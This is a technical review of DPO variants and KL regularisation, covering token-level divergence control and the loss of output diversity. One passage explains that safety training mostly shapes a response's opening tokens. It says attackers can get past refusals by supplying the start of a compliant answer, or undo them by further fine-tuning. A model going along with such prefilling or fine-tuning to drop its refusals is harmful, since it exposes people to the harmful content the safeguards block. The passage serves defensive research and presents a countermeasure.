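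The training statistics don't show where the win rate peaks. For DPO and SLiC, the win rate had little relationship to the loss or to how accurately the implicit reward picked preferred responses. Developers therefore need a separate measure of quality to choose β or a stopping point, as they do in RLHF.

### A few tokens with extreme changes

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) examined where in a response the divergence occurs. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, based on Mistral and Tulu 2, on 64,000 comparisons scored by GPT-4. The scores below are length-corrected results from AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a stronger model's. The accuracy columns give the share of held-out pairs in which the policy assigns the preferred response a higher probability.

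| β | Mistral score | Mistral accuracy | Tulu 2 score | Tulu 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | Degenerate output | 68.0% |

The best β was five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 that earlier projects had used for these models, but results worsened quickly at slightly lower values. Accuracy kept improving even as Tulu 2 broke down, because a smaller β lets the policy reverse more of the reference model's mistaken rankings without improving the responses it generates. Liu, Liu and Cohan chose checkpoints by validation loss, which Rafailov and colleagues found to be a poor guide to quality, so choosing checkpoints another way could change the best β.

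As β fell, the largest changes affected a small group of tokens. Some had an average log-ratio of about −10, which makes a token roughly 22,000 times less probable. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-response marker was suppressed most, and outputs generally grew longer as β fell. Liu, Liu and Cohan conclude that a sequence-level constraint doesn't effectively prevent extreme changes at individual tokens. They suggest that such changes make the model unstable, but they show only that the two occur together.

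The arithmetic supports their conclusion, because the DPO loss uses only the sum of a response's log-ratios, so changes of +0.1 at 100 tokens can cancel a change of −10 at another. Penalising the actual reverse KL would not necessarily prevent that change either. Suppose the reference policy would end a response with probability 0.5, and a log-ratio of −10 makes the trained policy about 22,000 times less likely to end it there, with the other tokens kept in proportion. The reverse KL at that position is only about 0.69 nats, because the trained policy almost never picks the suppressed token. A sequence-level penalty would also count any later divergence.

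#### Removing or replacing the reference

Liu, Liu and Cohan also trained the Mistral model without a reference policy, using β·log π_θ(y|x) as the implicit reward. They show that this corresponds to reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. At its best setting, the reference-free model scored 12.84 with an average length of 745 tokens, compared with 16.25 and 359 for DPO. In this comparison, the reference policy improved quality and limited response length.

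A stronger reference policy helped only in some cases. The Mistral model scored 20.25 with a more capable Mistral model as its reference, but 15.37 with the much larger Llama 3 70B, lower than with its original reference. Tulu 2, which derives from Llama 2, improved slightly to 11.17 with Llama 3 as its reference but fell below its starting score with the Mistral reference. Liu, Liu and Cohan suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained.

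The best β was 1 for both successful pairings, far higher than with the usual reference. The stronger Mistral model already scored 20.55 on its own, so the trained model may have reached 20.25 mostly by moving towards it. This result doesn't show that a model trained with DPO can surpass a stronger reference.

### Penalising divergence on the policy's own samples

One proposed fix is to measure the KL that DPO leaves out. Song and colleagues base their version on a difference between what RLHF and DPO can guarantee. In RLHF, if the learned reward always lies between −R and R, the policy that maximises the regularised objective must score at least as well on that objective as the reference policy. Its expected reward can exceed the reference policy's by at most 2R, so its reverse KL is at most 2R/β.

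DPO has no such limit. Suppose the reference policy gives some response a probability of zero, and DPO learns implicit rewards that are 0.01 too low for all the others. At β = 0.1, their log-ratios are then 0.1 nats too low, so their total probability is e^−0.1 = 0.905. The remaining 9.5% goes to the response that the reference policy never gives, so the reverse KL is infinite. Real language models rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but the divergence can still be very large.

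Song and colleagues express the contrast in terms of coverage, the largest ratio of any response's probability under a policy to its probability under the reference. DPO is guaranteed to produce a near-optimal policy only if this ratio is bounded for every policy the model could represent. RLHF needs the bound only for policies within a certain KL of the reference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses this result to explain why PPO outperforms DPO when preference data lack variety. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can grow exponentially with KL, so the RLHF guarantee can also be weak.

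Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds a penalty λ·KL(π_θ‖π_ref) to the DPO loss. At each training step, the policy generates responses to some prompts, and HyPO uses these responses to estimate the sequence-level reverse-KL gradient. The method needs no reward model or new labels.

Song and colleagues tested it on the Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and three random seeds. GPT-4 judged which summaries won.

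| | Wins, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Wins, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 nats | 44.4% | 69.0 nats |
| HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 nats | 50.5% | 49.0 nats |

These summaries had at most 53 tokens, so 69 nats is at least 1.3 nats per token. The policy and the reference would often choose different words at that distance. When training continued for five passes through the data, HyPO also kept the divergence lower than DPO did.

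On general chat, the advantage was less consistent. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 26.0 on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length. DPO raised this to 28.4 and HyPO to 30.7. On MT-Bench, which uses two-turn conversations, the original model scored 8.10, DPO 7.75 and HyPO 8.09.

The results are good evidence that the added penalty reduces actual KL, but weaker evidence that HyPO outperforms DPO at the same KL. Rafailov and colleagues' curves suggest that a DPO run with a larger β, or an earlier checkpoint, might also produce better summaries at a lower KL. Testing whether the penalty helps beyond lowering KL would require comparing HyPO with such runs at 27 and 49 nats.

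### Adding a χ² term

Huang and colleagues keep training entirely on fixed comparisons but change the divergence in the derivation. They argue that KL is too weak because the optimum can raise a response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward/β. Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), starts from an objective with both a χ² and a KL penalty. In the DPO loss, this replaces each log-ratio, log z, with

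φ(z) = z + log z, where z = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

In φ(z) = z + log z, the z term comes from the χ² penalty and the log z term from the KL penalty. The logarithm keeps every probability above zero, so the rearrangement still works. For large z, φ grows roughly in proportion to z, so the optimal policy raises probabilities much less than it would under KL alone. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, KL alone lets the optimal policy raise a probability by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000, while χPO limits the factor to about 11, up to a constant. The χPO loss also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards.

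#### A rare response with a mistaken reward

Huang and colleagues' main example shows how this helps when the data lack a rare response. With 100 comparisons, their formula gives a reference probability of 0.5 to a safe response with reward 0.5, 0.49 to a poor response with reward 0, and 0.005 to each of two rare responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. If neither rare response appears in the data, there is no way to tell which is better, and the learned reward may be higher for the worse one.

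| β = 0.1 | Safe response | Rare response with a mistaken reward | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| χPO | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

The DPO policy does worse than the reference. Huang and colleagues point out that it has also lowered the probability of both responses in the data, the safe one and the poor one. According to their proofs, adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, a common remedy, doesn't solve the general problem either.

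Tuning β recovers much of the loss in this small case. At β = 0.2, DPO's expected gold reward is 0.42, compared with χPO's 0.47 at β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues make the stronger claim that, as data accumulate, DPO approaches the safe response's reward exponentially more slowly than χPO, even with the best β for each method.

#### What the guarantee requires

With n preference comparisons and a suitably chosen β, χPO's gold reward falls short of that of any policy π by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n). Here C is the average of π/π_ref over π's own responses, which equals 1 plus π's χ² divergence from the reference as defined earlier. The bound is therefore small when the data cover π well and, unlike DPO's, doesn't depend on the worst policy the model could represent.

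The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose the ideal β from the data. The bound assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the model can represent the regularised optimum, and that differences in implicit reward stay within a fixed limit for every pair of possible responses, including those outside the data.

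In the earlier pair with log-ratios of −5 and −15, z is close to zero for both responses, so φ(z) is almost the same as log z. The margin is 10.007 under χPO and 10 under DPO, so the loss hardly changes. On these two responses alone, χPO therefore permits the same fall in both probabilities as DPO. The limit in the last assumption stops an unseen response from absorbing too much of the lost probability. Clipping the loss can't enforce this limit, because the clip applies only to pairs in the data.

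## What changes when DPO controls divergence token by token?

Ordinary DPO adds up the log-ratios of a response's tokens and uses only the total. Several variants treat tokens separately, either by adding the KL divergence at each position to the loss or by giving some tokens more weight than others. Some of these variants score higher than DPO, but the experiments seldom show that finer control of divergence is the reason.

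### What one token's log-ratio means

DPO's implicit reward for a response is β·(ρ_1 + … + ρ_T), so it is tempting to read each β·ρ_t as the reward for one token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, give a more exact reading. Let V be the highest expected reward, minus the KL penalty, that any policy can get from a given prefix onwards. At the regularised optimum π*,

β·ρ_t = r_t + V(prefix after token t) − V(prefix before token t),

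where r_t is any reward that arrives with the token itself. The right-hand side is the token's advantage, which measures how much the token improves or damages the prospects of the response.

Summing these terms over a response cancels every V except the first, V(x), which equals β·log Z(x). V(x) drops out of the comparison as before, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss.

In the two-token model with β = 0.5 and a reward of 1 only for the sequence BC, V is 0.477 at the start, 0.717 after B and zero after A.

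| Token | V before | V after, plus any reward | β·ρ_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.477 | 0 | −0.477 |
| B | 0.477 | 0.717 | 0.240 |
| C, after B | 0.717 | 1 | 0.283 |
| D, after B | 0.717 | 0 | −0.717 |

B gets a positive log-ratio although the reward arrives only with C. We can't tell from the log-ratios which token was rewarded, because adding 0.3 to the reward for B and subtracting 0.3 from the reward for whatever token follows it would produce the same optimal policy and the same log-ratios. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any per-token reward up to shifts of this kind.

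This reading describes the optimum, which training may not reach. Comparing BC with a response that starts with A constrains only the total for BC. Comparing BC with BD isolates the second token, because both start with B. How well DPO divides credit among tokens therefore depends on the data and on how the model generalises.

The direct evidence that DPO learns which tokens matter is a handful of examples. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summaries, then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the offer from 38k to 250k and the "entry level position" to a "management position". The model's log-ratios picked out the altered words and stayed much the same elsewhere. Rafailov and colleagues call for larger studies. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) cites other researchers who found that the same signal can give too much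 importance to punctuation and line breaks.

A second test looks for good responses using beam search, which keeps several partial responses and extends the most probable ones. If the log-ratios behave like advantages, searching for the most probable text under the DPO policy should amount to searching for high reward. With five beams, win rates against the dataset's preferred summaries were 10–15% higher than with a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, as one would expect from over-optimising a flawed reward.

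### Deriving Token-level DPO

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (TDPO), start from a separate objective at each prefix. Let Q(z) be the expected reward if the policy picks token z and the reference policy writes the rest of the response. The advantage A(z) is Q(z) minus the average of Q over the reference policy's own choices. At each prefix, the policy maximises

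E[A(z)] − β·KL(π_θ‖π_ref), with z sampled from π_θ,

where both distributions are over the next token. This is a reverse-KL penalty, and its optimum has the familiar form

π*(z) = π_ref(z)·exp(Q(z)/β) / Z,

where Z now depends on the whole prefix. Rearranging gives

Q(z) = β·log(π*(z)/π_ref(z)) + β·log Z.

Two responses to the same prompt soon have different prefixes, so their Z terms would not cancel in a comparison. The advantage removes the problem. Subtracting the reference policy's average of Q also subtracts β·log Z, which is the same for every token at that prefix. For the token y_t in the response, this leaves

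A(y_t) = β·ρ_t − β·E[log(π*(z)/π_ref(z))], with z sampled from π_ref.

The average in the last term is −KL(π_ref‖π*), so

A(y_t) = β·ρ_t + β·KL(π_ref‖π*).

The objective penalises reverse KL, but the result contains a forward KL term because the advantage is each token's value minus the average value of tokens sampled from the reference policy.

Write F(y) for the sum of these next-token forward KLs along a response. Replacing π* with the policy being trained gives the first TDPO loss, with m as the usual DPO margin:

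TDPO1: −log σ(β·m − β·[F(y_l) − F(y_w)]).

The derivation assumes that the reference policy finishes every response, so its optimum differs from the one DPO is derived from. In the two-token model with β = 0.5, the reference policy would pick C half the time after B, which makes B worth 0.5. The odds of B against A are then e^(0.5/0.5) = 2.72, so B has a probability of 0.73, compared with 0.81 under DPO's optimum.

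#### Why the second version stops a gradient

TDPO1 doesn't limit divergence everywhere, because increasing F(y_w) also lowers its loss. Suppose a token in the preferred response has a probability of 0.5 under the reference policy and already has 0.9 under the policy being trained. DPO pushes up the token's logit (its score before the model converts scores to probabilities) in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Adding the forward-KL term changes that to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so TDPO1 pushes this already likely token five times as hard as DPO does.

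Zeng and colleagues wanted stable training more than fast training, so their second version treats F(y_w) as a constant when computing gradients. Writing sg for this stop-gradient operation, the loss is

TDPO2: −log σ(β·m − α·β·[F(y_l) − sg(F(y_w))]),

where α is an extra coefficient. Only divergence along the rejected response now has a gradient, and that gradient reduces it.

The extra term affects which tokens gain the probability that the rejected response loses. The table shows a position in a rejected response where three tokens are possible and the response used the first. The last three columns give the push on each token's logit in units of β, omitting a factor that depends on the preference pair but is the same for all three tokens.

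| | Reference | Policy | DPO | TDPO2, α = 0.5 | TDPO2, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected token | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Second token | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.7 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Third token | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 |

DPO mainly raises the token that is already most likely under the policy, whereas TDPO2 at α = 1 raises the alternatives in proportion to their reference probabilities. This gives TDPO2 some of the control that DPO lacks over responses outside the data, but only at prefixes in the data.

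That restriction matters because F(y) is a sum along responses from the dataset, not the policy's own samples. Averaged over responses sampled from the reference policy, F(y) would equal the sequence-level forward KL, by the chain rule. Preferred responses may resemble such samples when developers have fine-tuned the reference policy on them. Rejected responses, whose divergence TDPO2 reduces, usually don't. Neither version measures divergence after a prefix that only the trained policy would write.

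### What the TDPO experiments separate

In the first experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive continuations of film reviews from the IMDb dataset. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, and they measured reward and KL every 100 steps. Both versions of TDPO reached a higher reward than DPO at a given KL, and TDPO2 did best. Under DPO, divergence grew much faster along rejected responses than along preferred ones, while TDPO2 kept the two divergences closer together. Values of α from 1 to 5 made the reward harder to improve, so later experiments used 0.5.

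Comparing methods at equal KL is a strength of this test. It shows that TDPO can get more reward for the same divergence on a simple task, but scores from a sentiment classifier are weak evidence of whether people would prefer the reviews.

The second experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. It measured accuracy automatically, using the preferred responses in the test set, and measured diversity by the entropy of 25 sampled responses per prompt. The comparison also included f-DPO with forward KL, which replaces the reverse KL in DPO's derivation but does not control divergence token by token.

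| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| f-DPO, forward KL | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33% | 4.915 |

f-DPO and TDPO1 have almost the same entropy. Changing the direction of KL was therefore enough to produce nearly all of TDPO1's gain in diversity, although f-DPO lost accuracy. The accuracy gain has a different source. TDPO1, the loss that follows from the derivation, improved on DPO by only 0.65 percentage points. Another 7.25 points came with the stop-gradient and the choice of α.

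The experiment did not include a version of TDPO with reverse KL at each position, which would help separate the effect of token-level control from that of the KL direction. The default β of 0.1 may also have disadvantaged DPO, since Liu, Liu and Cohan found that much smaller values worked best for two larger models.

GPT-4 judged the quality of the dialogue. At a sampling temperature of 0.75, DPO and both versions of TDPO won at least half their comparisons with the dataset's preferred responses. On MT-Bench, TDPO2 had a higher win rate than the SFT model, PPO, DPO and TDPO1. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to better control of KL, but tuning could also explain the win rates.

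#### A comparison by other researchers

*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later found that TDPO had almost no advantage over DPO in quality. The paper tested TDPO as a baseline for its own method in four set-ups, using instruction-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. TDPO's win rates were within one percentage point of DPO's on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. On MT-Bench, TDPO's win rate was up to 1.5 points higher than DPO's in two set-ups and more than 3 points lower in the other two.

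Zhu and colleagues had an incentive to show their own method beating TDPO, but less incentive to show TDPO matching DPO so closely. They also used a stronger DPO baseline. For the 8-billion-parameter model, lowering DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.8% to 41.7%, a far larger difference than any they found between DPO and TDPO on this benchmark. They compared win rates, so their findings don't contradict TDPO's results on diversity or on reward at equal KL.

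### Letting β vary along the response

TDPO adds a term at every position but keeps a single β. Other methods give each token's log-ratio ρ_t its own coefficient β_t, so the loss uses β_1·ρ_1 + … + β_T·ρ_T instead of β times the total log-ratio. Whether this loss follows from a KL-regularised objective depends on what determines β_t.

If β_t depends only on the prompt and the tokens so far, the advantage formula still holds with β_t in place of β, and the V terms still cancel along the response. In the two-token model, with β set to 0.5 for the first token and 1 for the second, the optimal policy's log-ratios, weighted by β_t, sum to 0.599 for BC and −0.401 for every other response. The difference is exactly 1, which is BC's reward, so a DPO-style loss needs no correction.

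The cancellation fails if the derivation solves each position on its own and ignores the value of later tokens. The optimum at a position then satisfies

r_t = β_t·ρ_t + β_t·log Z_t,

where Z_t, the position's partition function, depends on the prefix. Once two responses diverge, they have different prefixes and different values of Z_t. In the same example, BC has a weighted log-ratio of only 0.380. The missing 0.620 is β_2·log Z_2 after B, and a response starting with A has no matching term. The problem would arise even with a constant β, which is why TDPO needs the advantage to remove it.

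If β_t depends on the token chosen, the factor multiplying log Z_t differs between C and D, so the log Z_t terms don't cancel even when two responses share the prefix B.

### Choosing which tokens count most

*SparsePO* (2024) uses masks to weight the reward and KL of each token in a response. It either derives the masks from the reference model's internal activations or learns them during preference training. One learned mask can weight both reward and KL, or each can have its own. Training produced partly sparse masks, and tokens that mattered for the preference got higher rewards and lower KL values. *SparsePO* reports consistent gains over response-level and token-level baselines. Separate masks are easier to interpret because a token's importance to the preference need not also determine how tightly the method constrains it.

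#### Weights from an earlier DPO run

TGDPO sets each token's weight using its implicit reward r̂_t, calculated from a model already trained with DPO. It multiplies the token's β by 1 + α·r̂_t in preferred responses and by 1 − α·r̂_t in rejected ones. With α = 0.5, a token with r̂_t = 0.4 has a weight of 1.2 in a preferred response and 0.8 in a rejected one. Training therefore gives more weight to tokens with positive rewards in preferred responses and to tokens with negative rewards in rejected ones.

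Zhu and colleagues solve each token position separately, so the partition functions don't cancel in their formula. They drop these terms, arguing that none of them depends on the policy being trained. Their theorem proves that adding a constant inside the sigmoid σ doesn't change which policy gives a single comparison the highest probability.

The derivation is more a motivation for TGDPO than a guarantee, because the theorem doesn't extend to a loss averaged over conflicting comparisons. Suppose 75% of people prefer one response and the missing terms add 1 to its log odds. The remaining margin should be ln 3 − 1 = 0.10, but when those terms are left out, the training target becomes 1.10. Weighting preferred and rejected responses differently also departs from the theory, because a response's reward then depends on whether it was preferred or rejected in that comparison.

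The experimental results are stronger. With the 8-billion-parameter model and pairs ranked by the reward model PairRM, TGDPO had win rates of 43.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 34.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 41.7% and 30.4% for DPO. Values of α from 0.5 to 2 gave similar results, so a lucky choice of α probably doesn't explain the improvement. When training continued until the loss converged, DPO fell to 30.7% and 17.9%, while TGDPO kept its scores.

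The source of the weights can greatly affect TGDPO's results. Starting from a model without preference training, TGDPO scored 12.8% on AlpacaEval 2 with weights from DPO and 26.9% with weights from SimPO, a method that drops the reference policy. DPO and SimPO themselves scored 9.9% and 16.4%. These results suggest that TGDPO gains from information about which tokens are good. Its extra training stage could also contribute, and a control that used the same amount of computation on DPO would help rule that out.

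#### Weights that change during training

Se-DPO gives each token a weight, which Zhao and colleagues call credit, and updates these weights as the policy learns. A small neural network computes each weight from the size of the token's current implicit reward and the reference model's entropy at that position. The weights average 1 within each response. For roughly the first 4% of training, every token has a weight of 1.

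The inputs come from a statistical argument that treats each token's implicit reward as a true value r plus independent noise with variance s². The weights that minimise noise in the weighted total for a fixed amount of signal are proportional to |r|/s². If two tokens have the same signal but one has four times the noise variance, the noisier token should get a quarter of the weight. Reference entropy is a proxy for noise, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.86 in a test run.

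Se-DPO is easier to justify as a rule for weighting tokens than as a rule for relaxing the KL constraint on important ones. Zhao and colleagues describe the weights as a way of allocating KL, but their algebra doesn't support this. They define a token's credit as β/β_t, so high credit means a weaker penalty. Their reward formula multiplies each token's log-ratio by β_t, which means the loss should divide the log-ratio by credit, but the loss they train multiplies it by credit.

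They also acknowledge that the partition functions don't cancel, and they treat the loss as an approximation. Keeping the average weight at 1 prevents a uniform increase in the weights, which would enlarge the leftover terms, but it doesn't remove those terms.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. ArmoRM and PairRM are the reward models that ranked the training responses, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are not corrected for response length.

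| | DPO | TGDPO | Se-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, PairRM | 41.7% | 43.9% | 47.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, ArmoRM | 40.8% | 42.5% | 50.6% |
| Arena-Hard, PairRM | 30.4% | 34.3% | 42.6% |
| Arena-Hard, ArmoRM | 36.2% | 40.5% | 43.3% |
| MT-Bench score, PairRM | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| MT-Bench score, ArmoRM | 8.2 | 7.9 | 6.9 |

Se-DPO's gains on the first two benchmarks are large, but its MT-Bench scores are lower. With PairRM data, it scored above 9 out of 10 on writing and the humanities but below 5 on reasoning, coding and mathematics. With ArmoRM data, its AlpacaEval 2 answers were 21% longer than DPO's. Se-DPO still led by 47.4% to 38.2% after correction for length, so length doesn't explain the whole gain.

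The DPO and TGDPO columns match Zhu and colleagues' results exactly, so Zhao and colleagues probably reused those figures rather than rerunning the baselines. If so, differences in training or judging could explain part of the gap.

The paper's own ablation is more informative. Freezing the weights at the end of the warm-up gave scores of only 41.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and 38.3% on Arena-Hard with ArmoRM data. Updating the weights therefore seems to matter, though freezing them so early in training is the least favourable test of fixed weights. TGDPO also uses fixed weights, taken from a finished DPO run, and it did better than this frozen version. None of these benchmark comparisons is made at equal KL, so they can't show that either method controls divergence better than DPO.

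### When training changes mainly the first few tokens

Divergence can also be uneven across positions without anyone planning it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained chat models with their base models on harmful answers. They found that the KL divergence between each pair of models was much larger at the first few tokens than later.

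A refusal usually starts with a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Even a base model tends to continue with a refusal once that phrase is in place, so safety training can succeed by changing little besides the opening. Such a change also keeps the KL penalty small, since the later tokens add almost no divergence. An attacker who supplies the opening of a compliant answer can therefore often get the model to continue it. Further fine-tuning can also undo the refusals by changing the first few tokens.

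Qi and colleagues therefore proposed a fine-tuning loss that protects early positions more strongly. For each token in the new training data, it is

−(2/β_t)·log σ(β_t·ρ_t),

where ρ_t is the log-ratio against the safety-trained model. The push on the log-ratio has size 2·σ(−β_t·ρ_t), which starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable. Once a token is about 7.4 times as probable as before, the push is 0.04 at β_t = 2 but still 0.90 at β_t = 0.1. Large values on the first five tokens and small ones afterwards let the model learn new content without rewriting how it opens a response.

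In their experiments, models trained this way kept more of their refusals after fine-tuning on harmful examples and still learned ordinary tasks. This is stronger evidence for control by position than the benchmark comparisons, because the researchers first identified the fragile positions and then constrained them. The loss applies to single responses, so it has no partition functions to cancel between a preferred and a rejected one. A schedule that depends only on position could also be used in a DPO loss without leaving uncancelled terms.

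## Does the KL penalty preserve diversity?

The KL penalty limits how much variety a policy loses, but it doesn't guarantee a varied policy. At the small values of β that developers often use, even a policy that maximises the objective exactly can put nearly all its probability on one kind of answer. Researchers disagree about whether changing the direction of the divergence helps, partly because they measure diversity in different ways.

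### Measures of diversity

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, distinguish per-input diversity, the variety among several answers to one prompt, from across-input diversity, the variety among answers to different prompts. A model that gives one fixed answer to each question has no per-input diversity, but its answers can still differ across questions. They measured both kinds by the number of distinct word sequences, the distance between sentence embeddings, and how often sentences contradict each other.

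Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Tracking it during training takes little compute, but a model can have high token entropy just by rewording the same idea.

In RLVR, researchers often use pass@k. If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose one model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 0.1% of the time, while another solves them 70% and 1% of the time. The first has the higher average pass@1, 45% against 36%, but the second has the higher average pass@128, 86% against 56%. Keeping some chance of success on hard problems therefore raises pass@k when k is large. But pass@k doesn't measure variety directly, since a model that gave the same correct answer to each problem every time would have a perfect score.

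### An early test of β

Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, using PPO with the KL penalty in the reward and β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Variation between summaries of different posts fell by a much smaller amount. The measure of contradiction between summaries did not differ meaningfully in either case.

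Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model had across-input diversity similar to or higher than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. The reward model alone therefore doesn't explain why RLHF made summaries of different posts more alike.

When Kirk and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 1, stronger penalties led to less varied summaries of each post, and generally to worse ones. This is unexpected, because as β grows, the optimum π* approaches the SFT model, whose summaries were more varied. The result suggests that PPO ended far from its optimum at the higher settings, but the experiment didn't identify why. With only one small model and one task, it is weak evidence that a stronger penalty generally reduces diversity, but it does show that developers can't assume a larger β will restore diversity.

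### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

The usual explanation for lost diversity is the direction of the KL divergence. If we fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two separate peaks, or modes, minimising reverse KL puts the curve over one peak, because reverse KL heavily penalises placing probability where the target has almost none. Minimising forward KL stretches the curve across both peaks, because forward KL heavily penalises giving too little probability to anything the target often produces. People therefore call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering".

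Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, applied this idea to DPO. Their method, f-DPO, covers a family of divergences defined by a function f of the ratio u = π_θ/π_ref, averaged over the reference policy's responses. For divergences whose derivative f′ is undefined at zero, the reward at the optimum is β·f′(u) plus a constant that cancels between two responses. The loss for one comparison becomes

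−log σ(β·[f′(u_w) − f′(u_l)]),

where u_w and u_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses. Reverse KL has f′(u) = log u + 1, which gives ordinary DPO. Forward KL has f′(u) = −1/u.

Wang and colleagues concluded that reverse KL gives the best alignment performance but reduces diversity, and that other divergences trade the two off differently. In a later comparison by Zeng and colleagues, forward KL raised entropy but lowered accuracy, which fits this conclusion.

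Some of the difference may come from how much each loss changes the policy at the same β. When 75% of people prefer one response and β = 0.1, DPO's optimal margin of about 11 nats, given earlier, makes u_w 59,000 times u_l. The forward KL loss can reach its optimum by leaving the preferred response's probability unchanged and making the rejected one 12 times less probable. A smaller change would preserve more diversity whichever divergence is used, so a fair test should compare the methods at equal reward.

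### When the optimum itself concentrates

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the picture of a bell curve fitted to a two-peaked target misleads people about language models. A bell curve has only one peak, so it must either cover one of the target's peaks or stretch across both. A flexible model can match the whole target under either direction of KL. Maximising the regularised objective amounts to minimising divergence from its optimum, π*, so diversity depends on whether π* is itself varied.

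To find out, divide the formula for π* at one response by the same formula at another. The normalising term Z(x) cancels, leaving

π*(y_1)/π*(y_2) = [π_ref(y_1)/π_ref(y_2)]·exp((r_1 − r_2)/β).

If one answer's reward is Δ higher than another's, its odds relative to that answer are the reference odds multiplied by exp(Δ/β). Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep their reference odds at every β. With Δ = 0.1 and β = 0.001, a commonly used value, the factor is e^100, or about 3 × 10^43. If the reference policy gives two answers equal probability, even this small difference in reward effectively eliminates the lower-reward answer.

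The next table applies this to a maths problem with two correct methods, one common and one rare, and compares three objectives at β = 0.1. The forward-KL column uses the optimum given earlier, β·π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)). The last column uses a method explained below.

| | Reward | Reference | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Reverse KL, rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | 1 | 0.15 | 0.937 | 0.860 | 0.500 |
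| Rare correct answer | 1 | 0.01 | 0.062 | 0.057 | 0.500 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0.84 | 0.0002 | 0.083 | 0.0001 |

The common answer stays 15 times as probable as the rare one under either direction of KL. At this β, forward KL covers more of the reference distribution only by giving more probability to the wrong answer.

Suppose the rare answer now has a reward of 1.05. Under reverse KL, it is then e^(0.05/β)/15 times as probable as the common answer, and the two are equally probable at β = 0.018. At β = 0.1 the common answer is about nine times as probable as the rare one, but at β = 0.01 the rare one is about ten times as probable as the common one. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the same calculation predicted that the preferred answer would switch at β = 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10. Lowering β can therefore shift most of the probability from one answer to the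 other without making the policy more varied.

"Mode collapse" is a slightly misleading name for the equal-reward case. GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as varied only if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability. The optimal policy fails that standard, but its imbalance comes from the reference policy. Among correct answers with equal rewards, it is exactly as varied as the reference policy.

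The optimum of the KL-regularised objective can't reduce pass@k on a training problem. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, it raises the total probability of a correct answer, and pass@k depends only on that total. When pass@k falls in RLVR, it must be because training didn't reach the optimum or because training on some problems changed the model's answers to others.

### How training can overshoot

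Policy-gradient training can favour common answers more than the optimum does. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple policy that chooses directly among outcomes. Under steady gradient ascent on expected reward, the log odds of outcome i against outcome j change at the rate

p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j,

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Two correct answers have the same a, so the more common one pulls ahead.

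In the maths example, training without a KL penalty would widen the odds between the two correct answers from 15:1 to about 320:1 by the time the wrong answer's probability had fallen to 1%. The wider odds do not raise expected reward, because every split between the two correct answers earns the same.

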